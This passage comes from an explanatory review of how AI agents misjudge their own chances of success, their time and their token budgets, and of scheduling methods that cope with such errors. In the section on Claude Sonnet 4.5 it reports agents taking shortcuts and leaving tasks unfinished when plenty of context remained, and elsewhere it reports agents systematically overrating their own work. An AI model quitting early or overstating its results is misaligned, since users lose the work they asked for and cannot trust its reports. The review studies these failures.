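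Confidence fell about equally during successful and failed repairs, though for Claude it fell slightly more during the successful ones. An operator who stopped runs when confidence dropped would therefore have stopped both successful and failing runs. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the Sonnet models' confidence rose as they worked. This difference may be because the Sonnet models judged their own work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy of the model to judge an unfinished run. The models and tasks also differed.

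Estimates made before the repair tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work. The AUROC was 0.62 before and 0.58 after for GPT, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the model first estimated a 45% chance of success because it lacked the exact name of a browser setting. After it reviewed a sensible-looking repair, its estimate rose to 82%, but the repair failed.

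This evidence is weak because each model had only 22 to 35 successes, and none of the differences is statistically significant. For GPT, the 95% interval is 0.50 to 0.75 before the repair and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. All three differences are in the same direction, but that would happen by chance a quarter of the time. Still, the results give no sign that seeing the finished repair helps.

### Asking for bugs

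Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing copy to look for bugs before giving its estimate. In one task, a copy doing an ordinary review estimated an 85% chance of success for a small change that seemed to add a missing search field. A copy told to look for bugs found that a later step would still leave the field out, and estimated 25% for the change, which failed.

The instruction to look for bugs lowered average estimates by 12 to 15 points. That improves calibration for any overconfident agent, even one that learns nothing about which repairs are bad. GPT seems to have learned nothing about this, since its estimates fell by 11 points for good repairs and 12 for bad ones. Rescaling its ordinary estimates would have calibrated them much better. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points for good repairs and 16 for bad ones, and Gemini's fell by 5 and 18. This suggests that looking for bugs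 helped Claude and Gemini somewhat in telling bad repairs from good ones, but neither difference is statistically significant.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes overconfidence to agents' tendency to justify actions they have already chosen. That can't be the whole explanation, because the reviewing copies in Kaddour and colleagues' study were overconfident about repairs they hadn't made. Favoritism towards a model's own work can't fully explain it either. In a smaller test, GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's repairs higher than Gemini's, and both overestimated the success of both sets.

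### Small and large models on terminal tasks

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared GLM-5.2, a large open model, with two small ones on tasks done by typing commands into a terminal. Each model read the task description and estimated its chance of success before starting. The true success rates come from up to 32 attempts per task. The predictions below are the true rates plus the reported gaps.

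| | GLM-5.2 | Tmax-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite: predicted | 86% | 77% | 80% |
| TBLite: actual | 73% | 55% | 42% |
| TBLite: gap | 13 points | 22 points | 38 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: predicted | 77% | 56% | 63% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: actual | 62% | 32% | 22% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: gap | 15 points | 24 points | 41 points |

Terminal-Bench 2.1 is the harder benchmark. All three models lowered their predictions for it, but by slightly less than their success rates fell, so the gaps between predicted and actual success grew by 2 or 3 points. The predictions therefore reflected most of the extra difficulty, and most of the overconfidence was already present on the easier tasks.

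Suvarna and colleagues didn't measure discrimination separately, but their Brier scores give some indication of it. GLM-5.2 scored 0.21 on TBLite. If it had predicted its true average success rate of 73% for every task, as agent B would, it would have scored about 0.20. Any ability it had to distinguish the tasks it would complete from those it would fail did not make up for its overconfidence.

One task involved setting up a server with token-based logins. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts (81%), close to its prediction, but Qwen3.5-9B failed in all 32.

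### The newest models

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Each task, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, is scored on how well the result performs on hidden test cases, with no pass mark. Each model did every task eight times and then forecast the score of each attempt from a log of the run.

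All 14 models overestimated their hidden scores, by 21 points on average. They also gave ranges that should have contained the true score 80% of the time. The true score was within the range in 55% of runs, below it in 44%, and almost never above it.

Most of the error came from the difference between the hidden cases and the examples the agents had. Agents scored about 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the examples, but expected to score only 5.5 points lower. Even agents that knew their scores on the examples overestimated their hidden scores by 18.5 points. In a computer-aided design task, Google's Gemini 4 Argon rebuilt the example parts exactly but missed details of similar hidden parts. It was the most overconfident model, overestimating its scores by 40 points.

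The forecasts were more useful for choosing between attempts. Compared with choosing at random, choosing the attempt with the highest forecast gave 41% of the improvement that choosing the best attempt would have given. These agents were somewhat like agent A, in that their forecasts were much too high but partly in the right order.

Cole and colleagues chose tasks that leading models found hard, so the models might be less overconfident on ordinary work. But *ArchEval v0.5* (2026) reports similar results for agents designing computer hardware. The agents predicted ranges for their designs' performance before a simulator tested them, and no agent had more than 22% of its ranges contain the simulator's result. Of the forecasts whose direction of error was known, 65% were too high.

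### Whether more capable models know themselves better

A model can become less overconfident just by completing more tasks, even if its predictions don't change. On TBLite, the three models' predictions were all between 77% and 86%, while their success rates ranged from 42% to 73%. The gap between predicted and actual success was 16 points smaller for Tmax-9B than for Qwen3.5-9B, the model it was further trained from, and 13 of those points came from completing more tasks.

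Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that models were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. As a model improves, a fixed set of tasks becomes easier for it, so its overconfidence on that set should shrink. It could still be as overconfident as before on a new set of harder tasks.

Discrimination is therefore better evidence of self-knowledge, but results differ between studies. Among the models Barkan and colleagues tested, it seemed to improve with capability in Claude models but not in GPT or Llama models. Even a model that discriminates well may know only which tasks are hard for models in general.

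Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested 20 models on six sets of questions. When one model said it could answer a question and another said it couldn't, they checked whether the first did better. After they adjusted for some models being better overall, the more confident model did better about as often as it did worse. Mathematics seemed to be an exception, but the reasoning models were trying to solve those problems when asked whether they could. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said they could answer.

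This may be why GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B gave the same estimate for the server task. It also means that a model could get better at judging difficulty, as the Claude models seemed to, without knowing anything specific about its own abilities. General judgments of difficulty are often good enough for deciding what to attempt, but they fail on tasks that similar models can do and the model itself can't.

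*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) looks at how well models predict other things about themselves, such as whether they will flatter the user. Frontier models predicted their own behavior no better than smaller models did, and their predictions were about as accurate for the smaller models as for themselves.

Training can improve a model's estimates of whether it will succeed, but it may mostly teach the model which tasks it tends to fail. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small agent for accurately estimating whether it would succeed at household tasks in a text-based game. The trained agent could tell from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail. It was worse at telling which of several attempts at the same task would fail, which it would need to know to decide whether to abandon an attempt and start again.

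### Whether agents act on the probabilities they state

A model could state one probability of success and act on another. To check for this in the contract experiment, Barkan and colleagues looked for a threshold at each level of earnings, with the model accepting contracts it rated above the threshold and declining those it rated below. These thresholds predicted nearly all the decisions. The thresholds also showed that the models were averse to risk. For example, a model that only just accepts at 75% must weigh a one-dollar loss three times as heavily as a one-dollar gain, because 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3.

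So the models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated probabilities, and were poor mainly because those probabilities were too high. However, each model wrote its probability immediately before its decision, in the same reply, so it may have made the decision fit the number. To rule this out, researchers could ask for the probability in one session and the decision in another.

Other studies have found information in models that their stated estimates leave out. Before training, the uncertainty of Hathidara's agent about which token to write next predicted success better than the percentage it stated. Moran and Whiting gave a simple statistical program the reasoning that models wrote while judging whether they could answer. On three of the six sets of questions, the program predicted success better than the models' own yes-or-no judgments. In half of Cole and colleagues' engineering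 runs, the agent warned that its work might fail on new cases, but its forecasts for those runs were as inflated as for the rest.

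## What mistaken beliefs about limits do to behaviour

An agent can be badly wrong about its own limits without harm if the mistake hardly changes what it does, but even a small mistake can cause serious problems if the agent has a deadline.

### Thinking for the wrong length of time

In the worked example of when to stop thinking, the agent's answer was worth 100(1 − e^(−t/10)) points after t seconds, and the agent lost 2 points for each second it spent thinking. The 10 is the agent's time constant, which measures how slowly its answers improve.

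Suppose the agent believes its time constant is T, although the true value is still 10. It stops after T ln(50/T) seconds, when it expects its answer to be improving by only 2 points a second.

| Believed time constant | Seconds of thought | Quality it expects | Quality it gets | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 98 | 32.4 | 24.6 |
| 5 | 11.5 | 90 | 68.4 | 45.4 |
| 10 (correct) | 16.1 | 80 | 80.0 | 47.8 |
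| 20 | 18.3 | 60 | 84.0 | 47.3 |
| 30 | 15.3 | 40 | 78.4 | 47.8 |
| 40 | 8.9 | 20 | 59.0 | 41.2 |
| Above 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that thinks it is twice as fast as it is loses about 2.5 points, and one that thinks it is half as fast loses about 0.5. These losses are small because, near the best stopping time, another second gains about as many points as it loses. Stopping one second too early or too late loses about 0.1 points, and being off by four seconds loses between 1 and 2.

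When the agent believes it is slow, it expects to need more time for a good answer but to gain less from each second. The effects of these expectations on its thinking time partly cancel, so it never thinks for more than about 18.4 seconds, whatever the value of T. At T = 30 they cancel almost exactly. As T rises above 30, the agent stops sooner, and once T reaches 50, even the first second doesn't seem worthwhile, so it doesn't think at all.

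So this agent stops trying only if its error is at least fivefold. Errors that large do occur. In Garikaparthi's test, GPT-5 typically predicted that it would run for about six times as long as it did.

### Missing a deadline

Suppose the agent in the table used a contract algorithm instead of an anytime algorithm, with the same final quality but no answer until the end. The agent thinks it has plenty of time and sets a contract of 16 seconds, but the deadline comes after 12. It has no answer, and 24 points are deducted for thinking time, so its net value is −24. A 12-second contract would have given it 45.9, so being wrong about the deadline by four seconds lost it about 70 points.

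With an anytime algorithm, the same mistake would have lost it nothing.

Even with a contract algorithm, expecting the deadline too early does much less harm than expecting it too late. An agent that expects it after 8 seconds and sets an 8-second contract scores 39.1, about 7 points less than it could have. An agent that is unsure of its deadline should therefore set the 8-second contract if it thinks there is even a 12% chance that the deadline will come after 8 seconds instead of 12. An agent that finishes early may simply be allowing for this risk.

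### Why some mistakes last

An agent that believes its time constant is 5 expects a quality of 90 and gets 68. If someone tells it the score, it can calculate that its time constant is really 10. The agent that believes its time constant is 20 can also correct itself, since it expects 60 and gets 84. On real tasks, either agent would need several scores, because results vary.

An agent that believes its constant is 60 never thinks about the problem. It gets nothing, as it expected, so its results always match its belief. It could test the belief by thinking for five seconds, which would lose it only about 2 points if it really is that slow and gain it 29 if its constant is 10. But it has no reason to run the test unless it considers what it might learn for later problems.

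Overconfident agents are more likely than underconfident ones to discover that they are wrong, provided they see their results. Without results, they can stay overconfident, like the models that reviewed finished repairs and still rated them too highly. An agent that underrates itself also gets useful evidence as long as it tries.

An agent that starts a task and then gives up may be in the worst position, because its unfinished work looks like evidence that the task was too long for it.

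### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its context window

The best-known example of an agent acting on a mistaken budget estimate is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. Cognition's developers used the model in Devin, their coding agent. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes it as the first model they had seen that seemed to keep track of its own context window.

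As the model neared its context limit, it summarized its progress and settled on repairs more quickly, which would make sense if it were about to run out of room. But it also took shortcuts and left tasks unfinished when it had plenty of room left. Its estimates of the tokens remaining were very precise but consistently too low. Developers call this behavior "context anxiety", although the name needn't imply that the model feels anything.

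The model's low estimates of its remaining context affected how it worked as well as when it stopped. It ran several commands at once early in a session and became more cautious as the context window filled. It also wrote more notes to itself near the end, and sometimes used more tokens on summaries than on the problem. These notes could leave out important details of the task, so they were a poor substitute for the context it was trying to save.

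The developers told the model at the start of the prompt not to finish early, but that wasn't enough, and they had to repeat the instruction at the end. They then found a simpler solution, which was to switch on a version of the model with a million-token context window but cap its use at 200,000 tokens. The model went back to working normally.

A model that has used 150,000 tokens of a 200,000-token window has 50,000 left. If it believes it has only 20,000, it may abandon a repair that needs 40,000. With a window of a million, it appears to have 850,000 left, so even a large underestimate wouldn't make it abandon the repair. Cognition had in effect replaced an estimate that was too low with one that was far too high, and the agent worked better. This was presumably safe because Cognition's own software summarized old material before the agent reached the real cap. Without that summarizing,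 an agent could have run out of room halfway through a repair, like the contract algorithm that misses its deadline.

The larger window is also the best evidence that the model's belief caused the problem, because it changed the apparent limit while the usable amount stayed at 200,000 tokens. But Cognition didn't report how often the model finished early with either window. These are developers' observations from building a product, and no published controlled experiment confirms them.

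Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the company's engineers saw the same behavior in their own harness and added context resets to deal with it. A reset clears the window and starts a fresh agent with a structured note about the work so far. Another post by an Anthropic engineer explains why compaction, the usual alternative, wasn't enough. Compaction replaces old text with a summary and lets the same agent carry on, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still finish early afterwards. Resets worked better, though they used extra tokens, slowed the agent down and made the harness more complicated.

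Neither company has shown why the model behaved this way. Finishing early may have been a good policy in training. If a run ended when the context window filled up, a model that carried on until then would have lost its work. The model may then have kept the habit in harnesses that could have let it continue.

### When the designers' beliefs are out of date

When Anthropic ran the same harness with a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, its engineers found that the behavior was gone and the resets had become "dead weight". The engineer's post says, a little more cautiously, that Opus 4.5 "largely removed" the behavior. The engineer dropped the resets and let the agents work in one continuous session, with compaction when the context window filled.

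The designers now held the mistaken belief. They had built the harness around something Claude Sonnet 4.5 couldn't do, and it made the new model slower and more expensive to run for no benefit. The engineer at Anthropic points out that every part of a harness depends on an assumption about what the model can't do by itself, and these assumptions can quickly become false as models improve.

This kind of mistake can also last. If a harness always triggers a reset before the model reaches its limit, the harness's designers may have few chances to see that the model no longer needs resets. The agent can't correct the mistake either, because it has no evidence of how it would have done without them.

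### Carrying on when a task is too hard

Agents also make the opposite mistake and keep working on tasks they won't complete. In Bai and colleagues' coding study, there were 230 tasks that all eight models solved and 100 that all eight failed. The models generally used more tokens on the 100 they all failed. The difference averaged less than half a million tokens per task for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but about 2 million for Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2. Human developers had fixed all these bugs, so the tasks were possible but too hard for these agents.

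Bai and colleagues think a likely explanation is that models can't reliably recognize when they should give up. That fits Lin and colleagues' finding that agents in failing runs usually still thought they could finish.

Even an agent with a sensible policy for when to give up would use more tokens on tasks it can't do than on tasks it can. Suppose it normally needs 1 million tokens to solve a task and gives up after 3 million. It will then use 2 million more tokens than usual on every task that is too hard, and it can't avoid this without also abandoning some tasks it would eventually have solved.

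Better evidence of waste comes from comparing runs of the same task. Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs by cost. The second-cheapest run was slightly more likely to succeed than the cheapest, but success then leveled off. In the most expensive runs, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files much more often. This suggests that repeated steps are a warning sign that agents don't act on, although the repetition may not have caused the failures, since an agent that is already stuck may go back over its work.

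### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

If an agent gives up early, we can't tell from that alone whether it was unable to do the task or wrongly thought it would take too long. Researchers argued about this in 2025 after Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave puzzles to models that reason at length before answering (*The Illusion of Thinking*, 2025). The team could make the puzzles harder one step at a time.

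The Tower of Hanoi attracted the most attention. A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, and the player moves it to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves, 8 take 255 and 10 take 1,023.

Shojaee and colleagues found that every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzles became hard enough. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet began to fail at around 8 disks. The models at first used more thinking tokens as the puzzles got harder, but near the point where they began to fail, they used fewer, even though most had much of their token budget left. The researchers concluded that these models had a basic limit on how well they could use extra thinking.

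When the models were given the algorithm for solving the puzzle, so that they only had to carry out the steps, they still failed at about the same number of disks as without it. This suggests that they struggled to carry out a long solution correctly rather than to find one.

Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a comment that he says Claude Opus mostly wrote. He pointed out that some of the puzzles in another test, River Crossing, had no solution. He also cited a run in which a model stopped listing Tower of Hanoi moves "to avoid making this too long".

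Lawsen estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens, so the moves for 12 disks take about 41,000 tokens, which fits within a budget of 64,000. Most of the models failed with far fewer disks, so the real limit can't explain their failures. Lawsen suggests that the models may have misjudged how much they could write. That would mean they either underestimated their budget or overestimated how many tokens the task required.

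Lawsen then asked several models to write a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They did this very accurately, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. The test shows that the models knew the method, but not that they could have listed all 32,767 moves without a mistake. The program is also a standard exercise that they had probably seen in training.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, starting each answer from where the last one had left the disks. The model still failed consistently at around 8 disks, so the length of each answer can't have been the only problem. Continuing from the middle may be harder in its own way, though, because the model has to work out how far it has got. On River Crossing puzzles that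 had solutions, it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs of people but struggled with 5 pairs and a small boat, so the length of a solution was a poor guide to what the model could do.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also had two copies of the model take turns at the Tower of Hanoi. The pair did worse, with trouble starting at 4 disks, but it kept using large numbers of tokens instead of giving up. In most trials, the two copies made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the solution. The researchers infer that the copies thought they could solve the puzzle. But the same model used more tokens on the same puzzle in one setup than in the other, so token use may depend on the setup as much as on any belief about the puzzle.

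A third explanation is that small random errors accumulate over many moves, which requires neither a failure of reasoning nor a mistaken belief. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it will solve about 73% of puzzles with 5 disks, 8% with 8 disks and almost none with 10. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports the same collapse when models listed the first moves for 10 disks with shuffled labels, which prevented them from relying on memorized solutions. A mathematical model of accumulating random errors fitted the results.

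If this is right, giving up on 10 disks may be a good decision, because the model's chance of getting every move right is tiny and writing them all out would waste tokens. Its stated reason, that the answer is too long, would be close to the truth.

### Does the worry cause the failure?

In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish giving up from getting the answer wrong. They gave six models Tower of Hanoi puzzles with 2 to 12 disks, and used other language models to find runs in which a model wrote that the answer would be too long to give in full.

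Such statements accompanied 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66% of DeepSeek-R1's, but only 5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Accuracy was 15 percentage points lower in runs with such statements, after adjusting for the model and the number of disks. Successful runs with such statements used about 2,300 more tokens than other successful runs.

Afterwards, Igbinedion and colleagues asked each model how many tokens its solution had taken. On average, the estimates were 24% too high in runs with worried statements and 19% too low in the others. The researchers suggest a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a model overestimates how much it will have to write, gives up, and therefore fails.

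The evidence for this is indirect. The models gave their estimates after answering, so we don't know what they believed when they decided whether to continue. A run that was already going badly could also have caused both the worry and the wrong answer.

A Claude model that said the full 12-disk solution wouldn't fit was right. By the researchers' own figures, each move takes Claude models about 25 tokens, so the solution needs about 102,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000.

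The researchers came closer to testing whether worry about length causes failures by training a small model, GPT-OSS-20B, on examples of correct reasoning that expressed no such worry. They then tested it on 30 puzzles at each of several disk counts left out of the training. On puzzles with 7 disks, the rate of statements expressing worry fell from 63% to 34%, but correct answers rose only from 1 to 2. With 5 disks, the rate fell from 28% to 12%, and correct answers rose from 23 to 25. A model trained on all the correct reasoning, including examples that expressed worry, solved only 14 of the 30 puzzles with 5 disks, so training on those examples may do harm. Still, reducing the statements of worry hardly improved results on the harder puzzles, which suggests that the model mostly lacked the ability to solve them.

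Cognition's method would be a better test. Researchers could give a model the same puzzle with different apparent limits, while always leaving enough room for the full answer. If accuracy rose with the apparent limit, the model's belief about the limit was causing some of its errors.

### What later models do

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up on the puzzles much less often than Claude Sonnet 3.7 did. 11% of its failures included a statement that the answer was too long, compared with 73% for the older model. This is surprising because Sonnet 4.5 became known for finishing early, but listing moves in a single answer is a very different task from a long coding session. An agent can also cut corners in its code without writing that it is short of space.

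The newer model didn't solve many more of the hardest puzzles, though. Igbinedion and colleagues report that its accuracy was 55% with 8 disks and 16% with 10, compared with 41% and 8% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. These figures must be approximate, because they don't correspond to whole numbers of puzzles out of the 30 of each size. When the newer model failed, it had usually tried to write out the moves and made a mistake. Claude Sonnet 3.7 might have failed on most of the same puzzles even if it had been equally willing to try.

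More recent models may also be better at choosing when to think. *TuringSpace* (2026) compares ten models on interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs. The stronger models used relatively more thinking tokens on the hardest quarter of the tasks than on the easiest quarter, while the weaker ones thought for almost as long on both. Shojaee and colleagues found that a model's thinking falls again on tasks far beyond its ability, but this comparison doesn't show whether the same happens here.

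Some models still finish early, as Claude Fable 5.1 did in Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's timing experiment. The model may have judged that the work was done, which would be a mistake about the task, not about how much time was left.

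## Methods that work when self-estimates are wrong

The agent that set a 16-second contract had no result when the deadline came at 12 seconds, because it had planned all its time around one estimate. It could have avoided this without a better estimate. Some methods work even if the agent has no idea how much time it has or needs, but they use a lot of extra computation. Others use less but need better information.

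### When the deadline is unknown

A contract algorithm must be given its running time in advance. An agent that doesn't know its deadline can still use one by running it repeatedly, for 1 second, then 2, then 4, then 8, and so on. When the agent is interrupted, it returns the answer from the longest run it has finished.

| Length of contract | Finishes after | Share of elapsed time when it finishes | Share just before the next one finishes |
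|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 33% |
| 2 | 3 | 67% | 29% |
| 4 | 7 | 57% | 27% |
| 8 | 15 | 53% | 26% |
| 16 | 31 | 52% | 25% |

The longest finished contract's share of the elapsed time never falls below a quarter. A contract of length 2^k finishes after 1 + 2 + … + 2^k = 2^(k+1) − 1 seconds, and it remains the longest finished contract until the next one finishes, after 2^(k+2) − 1 seconds. Any interruption during this period therefore comes before 4 × 2^k seconds, which is four times the contract's length.

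*Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (Angelopoulos and Kamali, 2020) credits this result to a 1991 paper by Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein, which also showed that no schedule can guarantee more than a quarter. If each contract is *a* times as long as the last, the elapsed time can reach *a*²/(*a* − 1) times the length of the longest finished contract. This ratio is 4 when *a* is 2, and 4.5 when *a* is 1.5 or 3. With slower growth, the agent spends too much time on short contracts. With faster growth, it can lose more work when interrupted during a long one.

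In other words, an agent that doesn't know the deadline is guaranteed to do at least as well as one that does, if its computer is four times as fast.

In the example with the 12-second deadline, the doubling schedule would have finished its 4-second contract, for a quality of 33. Subtracting 24 points for time leaves a net value of 9. That is much better than −24, but well below the 45.9 the agent would have got if it had known the deadline.

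### When the running time is unknown

An agent searching for a proof may have plenty of time but no idea how long the search will take. If the search makes random choices, an unlucky start can make it run for hours, and the agent may do better to restart. The agent then has to decide how long to give each run.

Suppose a quarter of runs find the proof after exactly 4 minutes and the rest never find it. An agent that knew this would stop every run after 4 minutes and would need four runs on average, or 16 minutes. Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman proved in 1993 that when the agent knows the distribution of running times, it can always do best by giving every run the same limit.

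They also found a sequence of limits for an agent that knows nothing about the distribution. It begins

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

To extend the sequence, we repeat the sequence so far and then append twice its largest number. The first 15 runs are eight of 1 minute, four of 2 minutes, two of 4 minutes and one of 8 minutes, so each length gets 8 minutes in total.

The agent spends an equal share of its time on each run length, including the best one, and the number of lengths grows by only one each time the longest run doubles. This limits how much time the agent loses by not knowing the distribution. If the best schedule for a known distribution takes ℓ units of time on average, the universal sequence takes at most a constant times ℓ log ℓ. In our example, it takes about 44 minutes on average, compared with 16 for the agent that knows the right limit, while an agent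 that never restarts fails three times out of four.

The plain doubling schedule would be a bad choice here because its average time is infinite. After the first two runs, each run has a one-in-four chance of success but is twice as long as the last. With each further failure, the probability of needing another run falls by a quarter, while the total time spent roughly doubles. The universal sequence avoids this by going back to short runs after every long one.

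*Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025) applies restarts to programs that plan a robot's movements by random sampling. It notes that Luby and his colleagues proved that no other schedule can improve on the logarithmic factor in their bound in the worst case.

### Using a prediction that may be wrong

Most agents know something about their deadline. For example, a hospital's diagnostic system may expect a question shortly before a scheduled operation. Angelopoulos and Kamali asked how such a system could benefit from a predicted deadline without depending on the prediction being correct.

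They adjust the lengths of the contracts so that one finishes at the predicted time. If the system expects the question after 60 seconds, it can run contracts of 4, 8, 16 and 32 seconds, which finish after 4, 12, 28 and 60 seconds. If the prediction is right, the system has the result of a 32-second contract. If the prediction is far off, the system still has the usual guarantee of a result from a contract at least a quarter as long as the elapsed time.

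The system can gain more from a correct prediction by making its contracts grow faster, but then it loses more when the prediction is wrong. The table gives the length of the longest finished contract as a share of elapsed time. (These are the limits for long schedules, and a short one like the example does slightly better.)

| Each contract is longer by a factor of | Prediction exactly right | Worst case |
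|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 67% | 22% |
| 5 | 80% | 16% |
| 10 | 90% | 9% |

Angelopoulos and Kamali proved that no schedule can improve one column without making the other worse. Suppose the prediction is either exactly right or wrong in the most harmful way. Tripling then gives a longer finished contract on average than doubling if the prediction is right more than one time in seven.

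However, a very small error can be as harmful as a large one. If the question comes after 59 seconds instead of 60, the 32-second contract is unfinished and the system has to use the result of the 16-second one. The system can protect itself with a buffer, for example by making every contract 10% shorter. The longest then takes 28.8 seconds and finishes after 54, and its result is available until the next contract finishes.

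The buffer should match the largest likely error. In a simulation, Angelopoulos and Kamali used predictions that were off by up to 10%. The elapsed time averaged about 2.23 times the longest finished contract with a 10% buffer, compared with 2.41 times with a 5% buffer and 2.85 times with a 30% buffer. The 10% buffer did better than plain doubling for 89% of the deadlines tested, and at least 20% better for 66% of them.

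These were computer-generated errors with a known bound, and real agents may make much larger ones. If the prediction can be off by up to a third in either direction, the method's guarantee is no better than that of plain doubling.

Angelopoulos and Kamali also considered a system that gets answers to yes-or-no questions about the deadline instead of a precise time. For example, the system could prepare two doubling schedules, one with contracts of 1, 2, 4 and so on and the other with contracts about 1.4 times as long, and ask whether the second will have the longer finished contract at the deadline. One correct answer raises the guaranteed share from 25% to 35%, and three correct answers raise it to 46%. A single wrong answer can bring it back down to 25%. With 100 questions, a more cautious version guarantees 43% even if up to ten of the answers are wrong.

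### Stopping a run that will exceed its budget

An agent can also start with a poor estimate and revise it as it works. TokenCast, the forecasting program trained on recorded runs, updates its forecast after every call to the model. Ouyang and colleagues tested whether these forecasts could save tokens when an operator sets a fixed budget. The operator would like to stop a run early if it is going to hit the limit, because such a run produces nothing.

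Researchers replayed 288 recorded runs by GPT-5.4 on 144 coding tasks, under seven different budgets. After each call, a controller added the tokens already used to a forecast of those still needed, and stopped the run if the total exceeded the budget. For each budget, the researchers chose between a low, middle and high forecast. They picked the forecast with which the controller used the fewest tokens on other runs while finishing at least as many of them as a plain token limit did.

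| Budget | Runs finished, with either method | Tokens per run, plain limit | Tokens per run, TokenCast | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 174,000 | 30.2% | 154,700 | 101,100 | 34.6% |
| 277,000 | 59.7% | 210,400 | 165,000 | 21.6% |
| 604,000 | 89.9% | 280,700 | 258,800 | 7.8% |

Across all seven budgets, TokenCast used 21.3% fewer tokens on average and finished the same share of runs. It saved the most at the tightest budget, where most runs would have hit the limit. Those runs would have accounted for about 121,000 of the 154,700 tokens per run, and we calculate that TokenCast avoided about 44% of that waste.

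A controller that relied on the agent's own forecasts finished 44% of runs on average, compared with 60% for TokenCast. It used 300,000 tokens per run, compared with TokenCast's 173,000, and more than half of its tokens went to making the forecasts. The plain limit, which doesn't need the agent's forecasts, would have worked better.

In this test, a run counts as finished if it reached its recorded end, whether or not it fixed the bug. This matters little for the comparison with a plain limit, because the controller could hardly ever finish a run that the limit would have stopped. Both must therefore have finished nearly the same runs, successful or not. But we can't tell how many working repairs the tokens produced.

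A replay also can't show how an agent would respond to the forecasts, because GPT-5.4 had already done the work and the controller couldn't change it. A live agent that learned it was heading over budget might switch to a smaller repair, or it might rush and make mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues leave live control to future work.

An agent's own judgment can still be useful for the simpler question of whether it can finish within its budget. In another replay, Lin and colleagues stopped a run when the model declared that it no longer could. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. If 100 runs use a million tokens each and 60 succeed, each success takes about 1.7 million tokens. Even with the smallest saving and the largest loss, stopping early would save 11.2 million tokens and lose 4.2 successes, or about 2.7 million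 tokens saved per lost success. Using the saved tokens on similar new tasks would therefore produce more successes than were lost.

### Showing the agent its budget

An agent doesn't have to estimate its remaining budget if the harness can measure it. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* announced that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had built-in "context awareness", which tracks the available tokens throughout a conversation. The gains it reports on long tasks, such as a 39% improvement in an internal test of search agents, came from clearing old material out of the context window and saving notes to files, so they don't show whether the token count helped.

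The same model became known for finishing early because it wrongly estimated that it was running out of tokens. An agent that tracks its tokens can therefore still misjudge how many it has left.

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. Its agents answered hard questions by searching the web and opening pages, with a separate limit on each. Without a running count of their use, the agents often stopped with most of their allowance unused, because they concluded that they had a good enough answer or were stuck. The researchers added a Budget Tracker, a short note after each result that gave the number of searches and page visits used and remaining.

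The tracker raised average accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets. Some of these gains are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, but chance alone would rarely produce gains in all nine. The table gives more detail for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online.

| | Limit for each tool | Accuracy | Searches | Pages opened | Cost per question |
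|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 cents |
| No tracker | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0 cents |
| No tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9 cents |
| With tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 cents |

With the tracker and a limit of 10, the agent did about as well as it did without the tracker and a limit of 100, at 31% lower cost. When the limit was 10 both with and without the tracker, the tracker raised the cost by about 31%, mainly because the agent used more of its allowance. Some of the difference in accuracy may be due to chance, because accuracy also rose by 2.1 points when the limit rose from 30 to 100, even though the agent averaged only half a search more per question.

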